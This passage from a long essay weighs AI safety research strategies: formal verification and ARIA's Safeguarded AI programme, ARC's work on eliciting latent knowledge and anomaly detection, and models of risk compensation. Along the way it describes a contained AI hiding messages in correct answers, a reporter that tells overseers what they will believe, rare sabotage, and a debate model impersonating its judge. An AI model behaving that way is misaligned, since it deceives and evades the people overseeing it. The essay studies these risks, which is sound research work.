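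The demanding specifications that Collman wanted are at levels 6 and 7. He doubted that the framework was worth much if researchers skipped them because they were hard. He thought a more formal statement of what safety requires would show how difficult the problem is and give people something to point to in regulation, and neither benefit requires a finished specification.

Assuming he had understood what the levels meant, Shah put the chance that anyone builds transformative AI this way in the near future at far below 1%. He could imagine a ban on frontier research with an exemption for systems that met such a specification in a few narrow domains, but he thought that was about as unlikely as a pause. Collman agreed with these estimates but disagreed with Shah about whether the attempt would be useful anyway.

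### Whether level 7 is possible in theory

Shah also thought that level 7 was impossible even in theory for a general AI, because it would require solving the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop. People sometimes want programs that stop, so a procedure that could always tell whether an AI had given people what they wanted would have to be able to tell whether any program will stop.

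The proof restricts the verifier more than the specification. Anyone can specify that a program must stop without having a method to determine whether every program does. Engineers can also design systems so that the proofs are manageable, and a verifier can reject any system it fails to prove safe, although it will then reject some safe systems.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove a related limit, that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once. They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, trusted if it is assumed to be safe, and an AGI if it always matches or exceeds human ability. These definitions are strict, and the proof does not cover a developer who would accept a one-in-a-billion chance of failure. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that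 the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental, and reports that even simplified versions of the problem of a system checking the meaning of its own output are NP-complete. This suggests that no efficient method works in every case, but engineers routinely solve many NP-complete problems of practical size.

Collman read level 7 more narrowly than it was written. He assumed that "in all contexts" was an overstatement and that a specification has to cover only contexts plausibly reachable from the present. He also added the condition that every powerful AI built by people or by their AI systems follows the specification or another one that it endorses. This makes the task smaller, but the condition is demanding. The guarantee would offer little assurance if one company ignored the specification, so countries and companies would have to coordinate before anyone could rely on it.

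Theory does not rule out this weaker version, but in practice nobody knows how to write down everything people want, even for a limited range of situations.

### Objections from people who verify software

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), objects that proofs are about symbols, not the world. His main example is the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to show that its software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the parachute, the atmosphere or a faulty transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would still leave about four-fifths of it.

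He also doubts the framework's goal of verifying that a DNA synthesis machine will not produce anything dangerous. He argues that predicting precisely what a new virus will do would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, researchers in Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one simplified cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

Ammann answers that safety requires accuracy, not precision. One could guarantee that a virus will not infect anyone by checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and showing that no pair lets the virus in. This check would also rule out some useful gene therapies, just as the reactor's verifier rejects some harmless proposals. She thinks Dickson offers a false choice between proof of perfect safety and rough estimates, because one can also prove that the chance of failure is at most 1%. Her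 answer reduces the problem from simulating a body to predicting how proteins interact, but no one can reliably do that for every protein in a new virus.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing software, likes formal verification and wants it to be one of the approaches people pursue, but in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* he argues that its advocates have overclaimed. He says even a small model with a few billion parameters is far too large for existing tools to verify. The framework can avoid this problem because its verifier can check what the model proposes instead of its parameters. His other objection is harder to meet. If a proof is relative to a world model, somebody still has to show that the world model is right, so the proof only moves the original problem. He would prefer people to spend the time asking directly what could go wrong.

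In reply to critics, Ammann narrows the claim. She thinks the approach suits fields with a solid scientific basis and no chaotic dynamics, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but does not find it promising for chatbots. She describes it as a way to contain an advanced AI and still get useful work out of it, not as a way to give the AI good goals. For example, a contained AI might hide a message in a correct solution, but if the verifier also proves that only one solution exists, the AI can only provide that solution or decline to answer.

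Ammann had said the method was for AI systems that might be able to exploit human psychology, and a reader of her post asked how anyone would write a sound model of that. If the answer was to restrict such systems to tasks with a provably unique solution, the reader wanted to know what share of valuable work those tasks make up. On the commercial side, Hatfield-Dodds says that explicit software will not outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best, and that whatever remains will carry its own risks. Another reader thought it "risible" to claim that anyone could verify non-trivial safety properties, but a third defended the plan for software security.

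### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, has committed £59 million to putting the framework into practice. David Dalrymple, the paper's first author, designed the programme, which began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. He wanted to show that AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials while a "gatekeeper" checked its outputs against a specification. The demonstrations were meant to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers.

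ARIA has since changed most of this plan. In November 2025 it stopped selecting a team that was to receive £18 million to develop the machine learning. In an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop would probably arrive without it. He had also come to think that he would more likely than not reject every applicant. The money went to software tools for modelling and proof.

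The agency then cancelled the second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity its main application. The original plan had allowed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, in which case a gatekeeper would have offered a much safer way to use it. According to the programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, progress in frontier AI had disproved that hypothesis. Ammann replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser.

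Ammann's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), gives a further reason for the change, which is that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, and is building open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents write software together with proofs that it is correct. There is good reason to think this can work. An earlier American military programme used formally verified components, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, that held up when hired attackers tried to break into real systems, among them a manned helicopter. Such proofs have taken a great deal of skilled labour, which AI might now supply.

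Physical systems remain a later goal, and the tools are supposed to handle certificates for neural networks that control machinery. A certificate is a compact mathematical object that is hard to find and easy to check. One example is a quantity that can only fall as the system runs, which proves that the system will settle down. An AI can search for the certificate while a small trusted program checks it. But how much AI can help depends on how aligned and reliable it is, and Ammann lists as an open question whether to assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

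The programme has delivered much less than originally planned, though it still has more than a year to run. ARIA gives the most detail about its project on pharmaceutical supply chains. The project's team interviewed more than 80 professionals, built a library of mathematical models and identified the most promising uses. It is now working with companies to build and test products. For the cybersecurity work, the latest version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* invites teams to work in eight-week cycles, building security-critical software with machine-checked proofs while a separate team attacks it.

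This could do a lot of good, but the specifications it requires are mostly at level 3, where people can say exactly what a firewall must never let through. Collman wanted people to attempt levels 6 and 7 and learn from their failures. ARIA changed course because AI advanced quickly and agreement on gatekeepers came slowly, so the change is weak evidence of how hard it would be to write a comprehensive specification.

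Dalrymple also expects AI companies to use the open-source tools to train models that are better at formal reasoning. A proof checker is harder to cheat than a set of tests, so it is a good source of training rewards, even for companies with no interest in gatekeepers.

### ARC's search for counterexamples

Dalrymple and colleagues write that one could require an AI never to give advice it believes to be harmful, instead of requiring it never to give harmful advice. That would avoid having to model the whole world, but somebody would need a reliable way to find out what the AI believes. ARC works on this problem, which it calls eliciting latent knowledge.

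Paul Christiano founded ARC in 2021. Its researchers test ideas on paper. One researcher, the builder, proposes a way to train an AI. Another, the breaker, then describes a plausible way that the training could go as planned and the AI still do something terrible. This story need not be likely. If it holds up, the builder revises the proposal or starts again. Researchers can discard bad ideas quickly this way because they don't have to train a model or wait for one capable enough to misbehave.

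Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu demonstrated the method in a December 2021 report. They imagined an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, works out what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions. People then choose the actions whose predicted video looks best. But a thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. People would then see only a diamond in the predicted video, even though the predictor might represent the theft internally, since it has to model what happens in the vault to predict the video.

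The builder therefore adds a reporter, a second network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train the reporter on cases where they know the answer and hope it will be truthful in the others.

The breaker replies that training could produce either of two reporters. One translates the information inside the predictor into plain language. The other predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. The two give the same answer whenever the people are right, so training cannot distinguish between them. They differ only when something has fooled the people, which is when the reporter is needed.

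The builder might try to favour the honest reporter by penalising slow ones, reasoning that simulating a person takes more computation than looking up the answer. The breaker then imagines a predictor that represents the world in terms so unlike ours that translating them would take even longer. Or the builder might use AI systems to help people understand the vault better, so that the people are harder to fool, which is roughly what debate tries to do. The breaker replies that the predictor may learn faster during training than people can, even with help, and that the dishonest reporter can simulate people who have had help too.

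In early 2022 ARC offered prizes for new proposals. It received 197 and paid out $274,000, but nobody solved the problem.

### Heuristic arguments

ARC then looked for a way to tell the two reporters apart by the reasons for their answers. A proof is one kind of reason, but proofs about large neural networks seem infeasible. In 2022, Christiano, Xu and Eric Neyman proposed using heuristic arguments instead. A heuristic argument estimates a quantity by treating its parts as unrelated until somebody points out a connection.

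Mathematicians reason this way about twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Near a large number n, about one number in ln n is prime. If n and n + 2 were unrelated, both would be prime about once in (ln n)² cases, which is often enough for there to be infinitely many pairs. Noticing that n + 2 is odd whenever n is odd raises the estimate, because odd numbers are more likely to be prime. Other connections lower it. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes, but the estimate fits the evidence well. Unlike a proof, a heuristic argument can always turn out to be wrong when someone notices a new connection.

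ARC hopes to automate this kind of reasoning and apply it to neural networks. In the vault example, the explanation might be that the predicted video shows a diamond throughout training because a diamond is sitting there. If somebody later proposes actions that would put a picture of a diamond in front of the camera, the predicted video still shows a diamond, but that explanation no longer accounts for it. The system can then raise an alarm even if nobody knows what has gone wrong. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. A second use is to estimate the probability of a disastrous output too rare to appear in any test. If an AI would sabotage its owners once in a billion conversations, a million trial conversations would almost certainly not reveal it.

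All of this assumes that when a network does something striking, there is a reason that somebody could write down and check. In 2025 Neyman published a conjecture that makes this assumption precise for reversible circuits of every size. One such circuit might turn strings of 30 bits into other strings of 30 bits. About a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambled its inputs at random, about 1,000 of those would produce outputs that also end in ten zeros. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if none did, so presumably something in the structure of a circuit with this property explains it. Neyman conjectures that there is an efficient checker that accepts every circuit with this property when given a suitable explanation of reasonable length, while no explanation can make it accept more than 1% of random circuits.

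If the conjecture is false, some systems behave in remarkable ways for reasons that nobody could ever check. This would seriously undermine ARC's plan, and it would be bad news for anyone else who hopes to understand a neural network by looking inside it.

Later in 2025 ARC adopted a more concrete goal. The simplest way to estimate how a network behaves on average is to run it on many random inputs. ARC wants to get an estimate at least as accurate, with the same amount of computation, by analysing the network's structure. It reported progress on wide networks with random weights, which have not learned anything, but trained networks are harder. In January 2026 ARC released a collection of tiny trained networks that perform simple tasks, such as finding the second-largest number in a list. The largest one its researchers thought they more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. They had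 put a good deal of effort into one with 432 parameters without reaching the same level of understanding.

### Whether these programmes have found deeper problems

Collman's ranking fits ARC better than it fits guaranteed safe AI. The problem with the two reporters comes from any training on human judgements, so it also applies to RLHF and debate. Better judges are fooled in fewer cases, but the breaker's argument still applies to the remaining ones. The problem is still open after nearly five years, about as long as it took to find a partial remedy for obfuscated arguments after their discovery.

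Collman predicted that difference, but it does not show that debate research finds only shallow problems. An argument with a flaw that nobody can feasibly find is a basic difficulty for any method in which one mind checks another's reasoning. The remedy is a theorem with explicit conditions, which is more than a superficial patch. Christiano also helped identify both problems, so at least some of the credit belongs to a way of thinking he brought to both debate and ARC.

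Guaranteed safe AI has so far produced a clearer account of already known difficulties. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Goodhart's law from 1975, and engineers knew long before 2024 that a proof about a model may not hold in the real world. The programme that might have gone further turned to problems it had a better chance of solving. That was sensible for a public funder with an end date, and such decisions may be common. People who want results tend to drop the part of a problem that is blocking them, whereas Collman was counting on researchers to keep working on it.

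His hopes also required someone outside the field to take notice. A regulator could cite a safety specification that no company can meet, but nobody has written one. ARC's findings are about imaginary vaults, random circuits and networks with a few hundred parameters, and it takes some training to see why they should worry anyone who runs an AI company. The DeepMind experiment on debate, in which a model impersonated its own judge, is much easier to explain to a minister.

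## How a real safety gain could raise total risk

Collman's case against debate research rests mainly on risk compensation. Even if debate or some other recipe removes some of the ways an AI system could cause a catastrophe, the people who decide what to build and when to release it may take risks they would otherwise have refused.

### How perceived risk could fall too far

Collman starts from the fact that people understand AI poorly, so they overlook or underestimate many of the ways it could fail. Research mostly fixes the failures that people understand. If it succeeds, those failures become rarer while the others stay as likely. Decision-makers judge the danger by the failures they know about, so their estimate falls by a larger proportion than the danger itself. They then take risks that fear had kept them from taking, such as releasing a more capable system or trusting it with alignment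 research.

Suppose that releasing a system carries a 30% chance of catastrophe, but the failures the company's leaders know about account for 8 of those 30 points. A new technique removes 6 of the 8. The actual risk falls by a fifth, from 30% to 24%, while the risk the leaders perceive falls by three-quarters, from 8% to 2%. Leaders who refused to release the system when they thought the risk was 8% might well release it at 2%, even though the actual risk is 24%.

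People also overestimate some dangers, but Collman did not expect the errors to cancel out, because being too cautious about one danger doesn't protect people from another.

The gap can appear even if everyone is honest and careful. Collman worried about researchers adjusting and retesting a method until it passes. Suppose every version they try is unsafe but has a 10% chance of passing the test. If the test's errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the first twenty versions passes is 88%. The researchers would then have a method with a good test result but no more reason to trust it than they had at the start. Collman wanted them to have a principled reason to expect success before the test, so that the test could serve as an independent check.

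He did not insist that a plan be likely to work. He thought there was perhaps a 25% chance that a low-risk way exists to solve alignment with the help of AI assistants and without a huge slowdown. He hesitated to put the chance that people would find and follow it as high as 10%, even if the most reckless organisations were not involved. But he thought even a 5% chance would be well worth taking if, in the other 95% of cases, people noticed that the plan was failing and changed course. People would not stay falsely confident for long in a recipe they could see failing.

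### Whether the argument proves too much

Shah replied that the argument "Proves Too Much". Engineers in every field fix the failures they know about and miss others. If that were enough to make their work harmful, most safety work in most fields would have been harmful, which is clearly wrong. He doubted that the people who put seat belts in cars had spent much time on risk compensation, so he thought he was right not to either. The next section looks at what happened to drivers after seat belts were introduced.

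Collman agreed that safety work in other fields had usually reduced risk without anyone worrying about this, but he gave several reasons why he thought AI was different.

People can build AI systems without understanding them, because training a network does not require knowing what it has learned. Someone who has built bridges for twenty years usually knows how bridges fail, and the public is used to trusting such people. People extend the same trust to an AI developer who has worked on language models for years, and the developer may also wrongly feel like an expert on how the system could fail.

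Another reason is that people may not get a second attempt after losing control of an AI. Car crashes show engineers what to fix and show everyone else how dangerous cars are, and accident figures prompt people to be more careful if they become too relaxed. Collman acknowledged that less severe AI failures also provide such lessons.

The most worrying systems are also very general. A system that can do almost anything can go wrong in many ways, so it is hard to argue that any list of its possible failures is complete. Each new generation of AI can solve kinds of problems that the last one could not, so the old one's safety record is a poor guide to how the new one will behave. Unexpected problems can also come from inside the system, whereas for a car they usually come from the road.

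Finally, the least cautious developer may matter more than the average one. When several parties can each take an action that affects everyone, the one that most underestimates the danger is likely to act first. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Research that reassures most companies only slightly could still lead one of them to release a disastrous system.

Collman was less worried about careless users than about companies and governments, so he also thought the right comparison was with how car designers and regulators, rather than drivers, behaved once seat belts existed.

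Shah did not see why any of this should lead to *large* risk compensation. Collman answered that it depended on the size of the initial error, because with AI the perceived risk can fall much further than the actual risk. This explains why people might become overconfident, but not how much their behaviour would change. For example, feeling reassured will not make a company release its model sooner if it was going to release it anyway.

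Shah proposed a test of that step. If lower perceived risk makes people more reckless, higher perceived risk should make them more careful. But if everyone stopped working on how to build safe AI, he expected the world to push ahead at almost the same speed. Collman agreed about developers who move fast and break things. But he was thinking of a future in which somebody has restrained those developers, and the remaining decisions belong to intelligent, well-informed people who are somewhat overconfident. He thought debate was the sort of method such people might wrongly trust.

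Recipe research would therefore do harm mainly in a world that had already achieved more coordination than most people expect. Collman could reply that those are the only worlds worth planning for, because he is pessimistic about a free-for-all. Shah disagreed, because even in a free-for-all, developers can adopt better techniques and make a disaster less likely.

They also differed about what counts as evidence. Collman thought we can learn "approximately nothing" about risk compensation in AI from the record of other industries. Shah accepted that such comparisons are often poor guides but thought reasoning from first principles is often worse. The hardest of Collman's reasons to dismiss is that an AI failure could be unrecoverable, since other industries discovered their overconfidence through failures they could recover from.

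### A model of one decision

Some invented numbers make it easier to see what the argument requires. Let d be the chance that a company deploys a powerful system now instead of waiting, p the chance of catastrophe if it deploys now, and r the chance if it waits, including any catastrophe after a later release. The total risk is

R = d·p + (1 − d)·r

Suppose that without a new technique d is 0.40, p is 0.30 and r is 0.10, so the total risk is 0.18. The technique reduces p to 0.24, but the new total risk also depends on how the company reacts.

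| Case | d | p | r | Total risk R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No technique | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.180 |
| Technique, no change in behaviour | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.156 |
| Technique, break-even reaction | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.180 |
| Technique, strong reaction | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.198 |
| Better technique, strong reaction | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.135 |

If the chance of deploying now rises above about 57%, the technique does more harm than good, even though it makes every deployment safer. Writing d′ and p′ for the values after the technique arrives, it does harm when

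(d′ − d)(p′ − r) > d(p − p′)

The left side is the extra chance that the company deploys now, multiplied by how much more dangerous deploying now is than waiting. The right side is the benefit in cases where the company would have deployed anyway.

Caution makes the world more vulnerable to this effect. If the company had only a 10% chance of deploying before the technique arrived, few deployments would benefit from it, and a rise to just over 14% would cancel the gain. A company already certain to deploy can only become safer. A sufficiently good technique also does no harm. In the example, any technique that brings p below 0.18 reduces the total risk even if the company then deploys for certain. The danger comes from techniques that are good enough to persuade people to deploy but not good enough to justify that decision. Collman expected debate to reach this stage first.

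The argument also requires waiting to be safer than deploying. If r and p had both been 0.30 before the technique arrived, the total risk would have been 0.30 whatever the company did. Afterwards it would be a weighted average of 0.24 and 0.30, so it could not be higher than before. Waiting would be no safer if nobody used the extra time well, or if a less careful company released a similar system in the meantime. A critic of recipe research therefore has to explain how the delay would reduce risk. Collman's remark that he would have welcomed most hands-on work if the world had 25 years suggests that he thought extra time would help a great deal.

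Some people think delay could make things worse. Critch mentions the possibility of a compute overhang, in which computing power accumulates while AI research is delayed, and a later breakthrough suddenly makes it possible to use all of it. In that case r might be greater than p, and earlier deployment would be an advantage. But this reasoning is easy to abuse. In *What just happened?* (2026), a former OpenAI researcher recalls colleagues using overhangs to defend speeding up whichever part of AI progress they wanted to work on, while assuming that some other bottleneck would limit the overall pace. That assumption fails if enough people speed up enough parts, because no bottleneck is left.

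With several companies, d becomes the chance that at least one of them deploys now. If ten companies each have an independent 5% chance of deploying now, d is about 0.40. If the technique raises each company's chance to a little over 11%, d rises to 0.70. Each company is still very likely to wait, but d has moved from the first row of the table to the fourth. The assumption of independence is unrealistic, because companies watch one another. A release by one might prompt the rest to follow, or a visible accident might stop them.

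### What happens in a race

Competition might lead companies to use a safety gain to move faster. *Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models the pressure to cut corners when several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins. A team's enmity, e, measures how much it would mind a rival's success. At 0 it does not care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

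Suppose there are two teams that know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by Δ. One can add a cost k for each unit of safety, which equals 1 in the original model. The leader can then afford a safety level of

s = Δ / (k·e)

up to a maximum of 1. If it took more precautions than this, its rival would do better by abandoning some of its own and overtaking. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, so there is a 70% chance of disaster. If a new technique halves the cost of safety, the leader can double its precautions without losing, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%.

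Making safety easier therefore helps in this model, which fits the paper's finding that enmity and additional teams are most dangerous when taking risks matters more than skill. But the model assumes that somebody will build the AI whatever happens. In the terms used above, d is already 1, so a technique can't lead anyone to stop waiting. The result supports Shah's view of a free-for-all but is little evidence about the more cautious world Collman had in mind.

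The answer can change if developers also choose how powerful a system to build. Robert Trager, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Paolo Bova and their co-authors have studied competition under a trade-off between safety and performance. A single developer is enough to show why such a trade-off matters. Suppose it earns v for each unit of capability x, the chance of catastrophe is ax², and it counts a catastrophe as a loss of L. It will choose the x that makes vx − aLx² as large as possible, which is v/(2aL). The chance of catastrophe at that point is

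ax² = v²/(4aL²)

If a technique halves a, the developer builds a system twice as capable, and the chance of catastrophe doubles, say from 5% to 10%. The developer knows the risk has doubled and accepts it because its profits have risen too.

This depends on each extra unit of capability earning as much as the last. If earnings grow with the logarithm of capability instead, the developer adds just enough capability to cancel the safety gain, and the risk stays the same. If the developer already has all the capability it can use, the risk falls by half. It is plausible that earnings from AI keep pace with capability, because a slightly better system can win a large market.

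L might also be too small. In *Sociotechnical AI safety*, Krueger imagines making a billion dollars from a system that has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. With eight billion people alive, the expected loss is 8,000 lives, nearly all of them those of people who would not share the money. Better information about the risk would not solve this problem, because the developer may already know the risk.

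### Solving the problems that leaders can see

In November 2025 Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, published *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*. He reaches a conclusion similar to Collman's without having to estimate a probability. He relies on the halt assumption, that leaders will not deploy an AI while a legible problem is unsolved. If so, solving legible problems brings deployment forward and leaves researchers less time to work on the illegible ones.

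Dai's examples of legible problems are a model that helps terrorists on request and one that openly says it wants to wipe out humanity. Most AI companies would want to fix these before a release. He was reluctant to give examples of illegible problems because readers are likely to think they aren't problems at all. After many requests, he listed some in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (Dai, 2025). AI might corrupt people's values by giving them too much power, or manipulate those values without anyone intending it to. Competition for status may also have shaped much of human morality, and if so, an AI that faithfully carried out that morality could produce frightening results. No company has a standard test for any of these problems.

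Dai concluded that work on highly legible problems does little to prevent catastrophe and may make it more likely. He thought that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then wait for a solution. The same research can therefore change from helpful to harmful. A team might spend years persuading executives that a problem is real, then bring deployment forward by solving it while other problems remain hidden. Dai wanted researchers to notice when that happens and move to something else.

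He applied the point to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations working on AI risk. He thought its warnings focused too much on a takeover by misaligned AI. If someone made a breakthrough in alignment, the public might conclude that there was no longer any reason to hold back.

Dai's leaders deploy once nothing remains on their list of problems, whereas the board in the earlier example deployed because its estimate fell from 8% to 2%. If the leaders are waiting for five problems to be solved, solving one sooner brings deployment forward only if it would otherwise have been solved last. Working on a problem that others would soon solve anyway may therefore bring deployment forward very little, while solving the hardest one could bring it forward by years. So the argument is a reason to avoid only the minority of legible problems that are holding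 up deployment.

Dai also considered a reply, drawn from Paul Christiano's defence of RLHF, that researchers may have to align present-day models before they can learn how to supervise much more capable ones. In that case, work on a legible problem is a step towards solving a less legible one. Dai doubted some of the details and would have asked Christiano whether there were even less legible problems to aim for. But if researchers do have to work on the legible problem first, abandoning it would not give them more time for the less legible one, because they could not start on it.

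### Whether leaders would wait

Several people who commented on Dai's post doubted that developers would halt because of unsolved legible problems. One said that unsolved alignment problems are already obvious and nobody in charge has halted development. Another expected competition to push companies into deploying a system even if everybody could see that it had a 20% chance of catastrophic safety problems. If they are right, solving legible problems does not change when companies deploy, so it can only make the deployed systems safer.

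A partial defence of the halt assumption is that the systems companies had released by then were not very dangerous. Leaders who tolerate known flaws in a chatbot might still stop if they thought the next system could kill people. But this makes the assumption a prediction about people who have not yet faced that situation, so nobody should be very confident in it.

Dai's own answer was to replace "legible safety problems" with problems that are likely to delay deployment, which leaves the logic the same. This rescues the argument but gives up its most useful feature, which is that anybody can make a reasonable guess about whether an executive understands a problem. It is much harder to know whether that executive would postpone a profitable release because of it.

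The post began with a case of this kind. Dai had felt uneasy on hearing that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment, even though he had long wanted more philosophers in the field. Another commenter suggested that Carlsmith might, for example, improve the document that sets out how Anthropic's models should behave. The commenter thought it extremely unlikely that Anthropic would postpone a model because this document was mediocre, so without Carlsmith the company would build dangerously capable AI on the same date with worse instructions. That seems right, and much recipe research probably also improves safety without changing when dangerous AI is built.

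The same commenter thought the best time to work on a danger might be when it has just become legible, because researchers can then study it in experiments. Dai had compared problems that were equally easy to make progress on, but legible problems are usually easier. A legible problem could therefore be the better choice even if solving it brought deployment forward a little.

A problem can also be partly legible to leaders, and an attempt to solve it may then convince them that it is serious. In the DeepMind experiment described earlier, researchers were testing a safety recipe when the model impersonated its judge. The result was an unusually clear demonstration of reward hacking.

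A problem can also be legible to some people and not to others. One reader suspected that researchers working on present-day methods already accept Dai's logic but apply it differently, because they think many technical problems are still illegible to the people who matter, company executives. The reader cited a 2023 talk in which the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris imagined a company about to deploy transformative AI and handling alignment as sensibly as it could. He asked what research done now would improve the company's plan. Someone who asks that is looking for solutions the company would otherwise lack when it needed them. Dai is more pessimistic about whether executives will ever recognise philosophical problems by themselves, so he wants people to start on those.

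Dai came to think it might be more effective to persuade leaders that there are probably important problems they cannot see. They would then know that an empty list of problems does not mean a system is safe, which would also make recipe research less dangerous. If the board in the earlier example had allowed for 22 percentage points of risk it could not identify, the technique would have reduced its estimate from 30% to 24%, and it would have had no reason to feel reassured.

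### Suspicion of arguments against good things

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, was suspicious of Dai's argument because of its form: if somebody makes a straightforward improvement, other people will respond badly, so nobody should make the improvement. He noted that the standard reply is that good things are good, and that a more sophisticated one is to fix the bad response. He did not fully endorse either reply, and he accepted that an argument of this form can be correct.

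Dai asked why Wentworth was not equally suspicious of the argument against making AI more capable. Many people who build capable AI believe they are making something good and trust others to handle safety. Wentworth answered that these people are directly building something dangerous, so the harm from their work depends less on other people's mistakes. Dai pointed out that even a dangerous AI does little harm until somebody deploys it too early or fails to secure it. A theoretical advance is even further removed from harm, yet many people who worry about AI would rather nobody made one.

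Dai's logic was stronger in this exchange, since nearly every argument about the effects of research depends on what other people do with it. Wentworth's suspicion is still a useful rule about evidence. Researchers can measure whether a technique makes a model less likely to deceive its judge, but the claim that it will lead a company to deploy too early is a forecast about particular people, and such forecasts are easy to invent. Anyone who wants to discourage the technique should be able to say whose decision it would change and roughly by how much.

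Wentworth was not much concerned about unfounded confidence, but he thought that people often solve legible problems in ways that make the illegible ones worse. His main example was RLHF. In the model above, making the illegible problems worse would raise p, the danger of deploying the system, so the technique could do harm even if nobody's behaviour changed.

### Whether any technical work is safe in itself

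Critch argues that the value of technical work depends on who uses it. This applies whatever leaders believe about risk, because people can misuse any advance in AI safety. An AI that obeys its user can help that user build an unsafe AI. Tools for understanding a model's inner workings also help developers improve it faster, and a truthful AI will give true answers to someone building something dangerous. Critch thinks advances in alignment almost always speed up AI development, because companies want AI systems that do what people ask.

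He does not conclude that people should stop making such advances. He thinks faster development sometimes makes the world safer, and he was glad that OpenAI released GPT-4 quickly because the release showed the public what was coming. He asks researchers to think explicitly about how others will use their results, and admits that he has no shortcut for doing so.

One of Critch's readers objected that a researcher does not always need a social model. Suppose the main danger is that people will fail to make AI do what anyone wants, and the danger of the wrong people controlling it is much smaller. Research on obedience would then reduce risk on average, even if some people used it with bad intentions. The objection is fair, but comparing the two dangers already requires a simple social model. Critch rejects the assumption that work will reduce risk just because it has "safety" in its name.

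The effect of debate on total risk depends on which companies would use it, whether they would otherwise train their models with a less reliable method, and whether anyone would release a system because of a favorable result from debate. If a company was going to use an AI judge anyway, adding a critic changes p but hardly changes d. If a government allows a release only because of a safety case based on debate, debate could change d a great deal. Most experiments on debate so far belong to the first case, while the safety case sketch by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute is meant for something closer to the second.

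### How many researchers consider this

Collman's impression was that researchers rarely weigh risk compensation when they choose projects and dismiss his kind of argument as one that would count against anything. Shah's answers fit that description, although he thought this approach was the right policy.

The best evidence about a wider group comes from *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), published by FAR.AI, a research non-profit. It reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked which research direction or other activity would most reduce existential risk, and whether it could backfire. The interviewer often asked specifically whether the work might speed up AI capabilities, and interviewees commonly objected to thinking in those terms. They said that all useful safety research could do that, and that the alternative was to do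 no safety research.

Ajeya Cotra gave a more detailed answer, imagining cars driving through fog across a landscape with piles of gold, spikes, and a cliff at the far end. If somebody clears the fog, the drivers will go faster to reach the gold. She would still clear it if they were already heading for the cliff. But clearing the fog represents a better understanding of the danger, so the analogy supports problem-finding research more directly than it supports recipes. A recipe is more like better brakes, which the drivers may trust without seeing any further ahead.

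The people interviewed were willing to think that their field had done harm. Five thought the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, all founded partly out of concern about safety, was probably bad. Adam Gleave said the AI safety community's record had "quite possibly" been harmful for the world. A few participants, however, thought people in the field already spent too much time on theories of impact.

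These interviews give Collman some support. The experts had thought about backfire, but mainly through faster progress and competition between companies rather than false reassurance. Their focus on speed is unsurprising, though, because the interviewer usually asked about it. The sample was also small and chosen for variety rather than to be representative, and nobody from MIRI was available, so it lacked some of the people most likely to share Collman's concern.

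Others have gone further and advised withholding research. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* quotes Connor Leahy, who warned that alignment work could speed up the arrival of powerful AI. He urged researchers to be very careful about whom they share it with, and perhaps to avoid some kinds altogether. A commenter on Dai's post thought this sort of worry had done more harm than good, because it had frightened people away from concrete ideas about alignment while the companies advancing AI had always ignored the worry.

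Even researchers who consider the effect may not judge it well. *What just happened?*, whose author joined OpenAI in 2021, argues that concern about impact made people in the field less rational. The future could go in so many ways that somebody who wants to work on a project can nearly always find one in which it helps. The author writes that this led to extremely motivated reasoning inside AI companies about what would have happened without a given piece of work. The author is not confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, since settling that would take the same kind of large-scale forecasting. Asking researchers to estimate how others will react to their work may therefore achieve little if their jobs depend on the answer.

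## Evidence on risk compensation from other fields

Shah's example of seat belts is a good place to start because economists have argued about them since the 1970s and governments record road deaths. Other fields have less data, but some resemble AI more closely because the people who reacted to the safety measure were builders, manufacturers or regulators.

### How much of the benefit disappears

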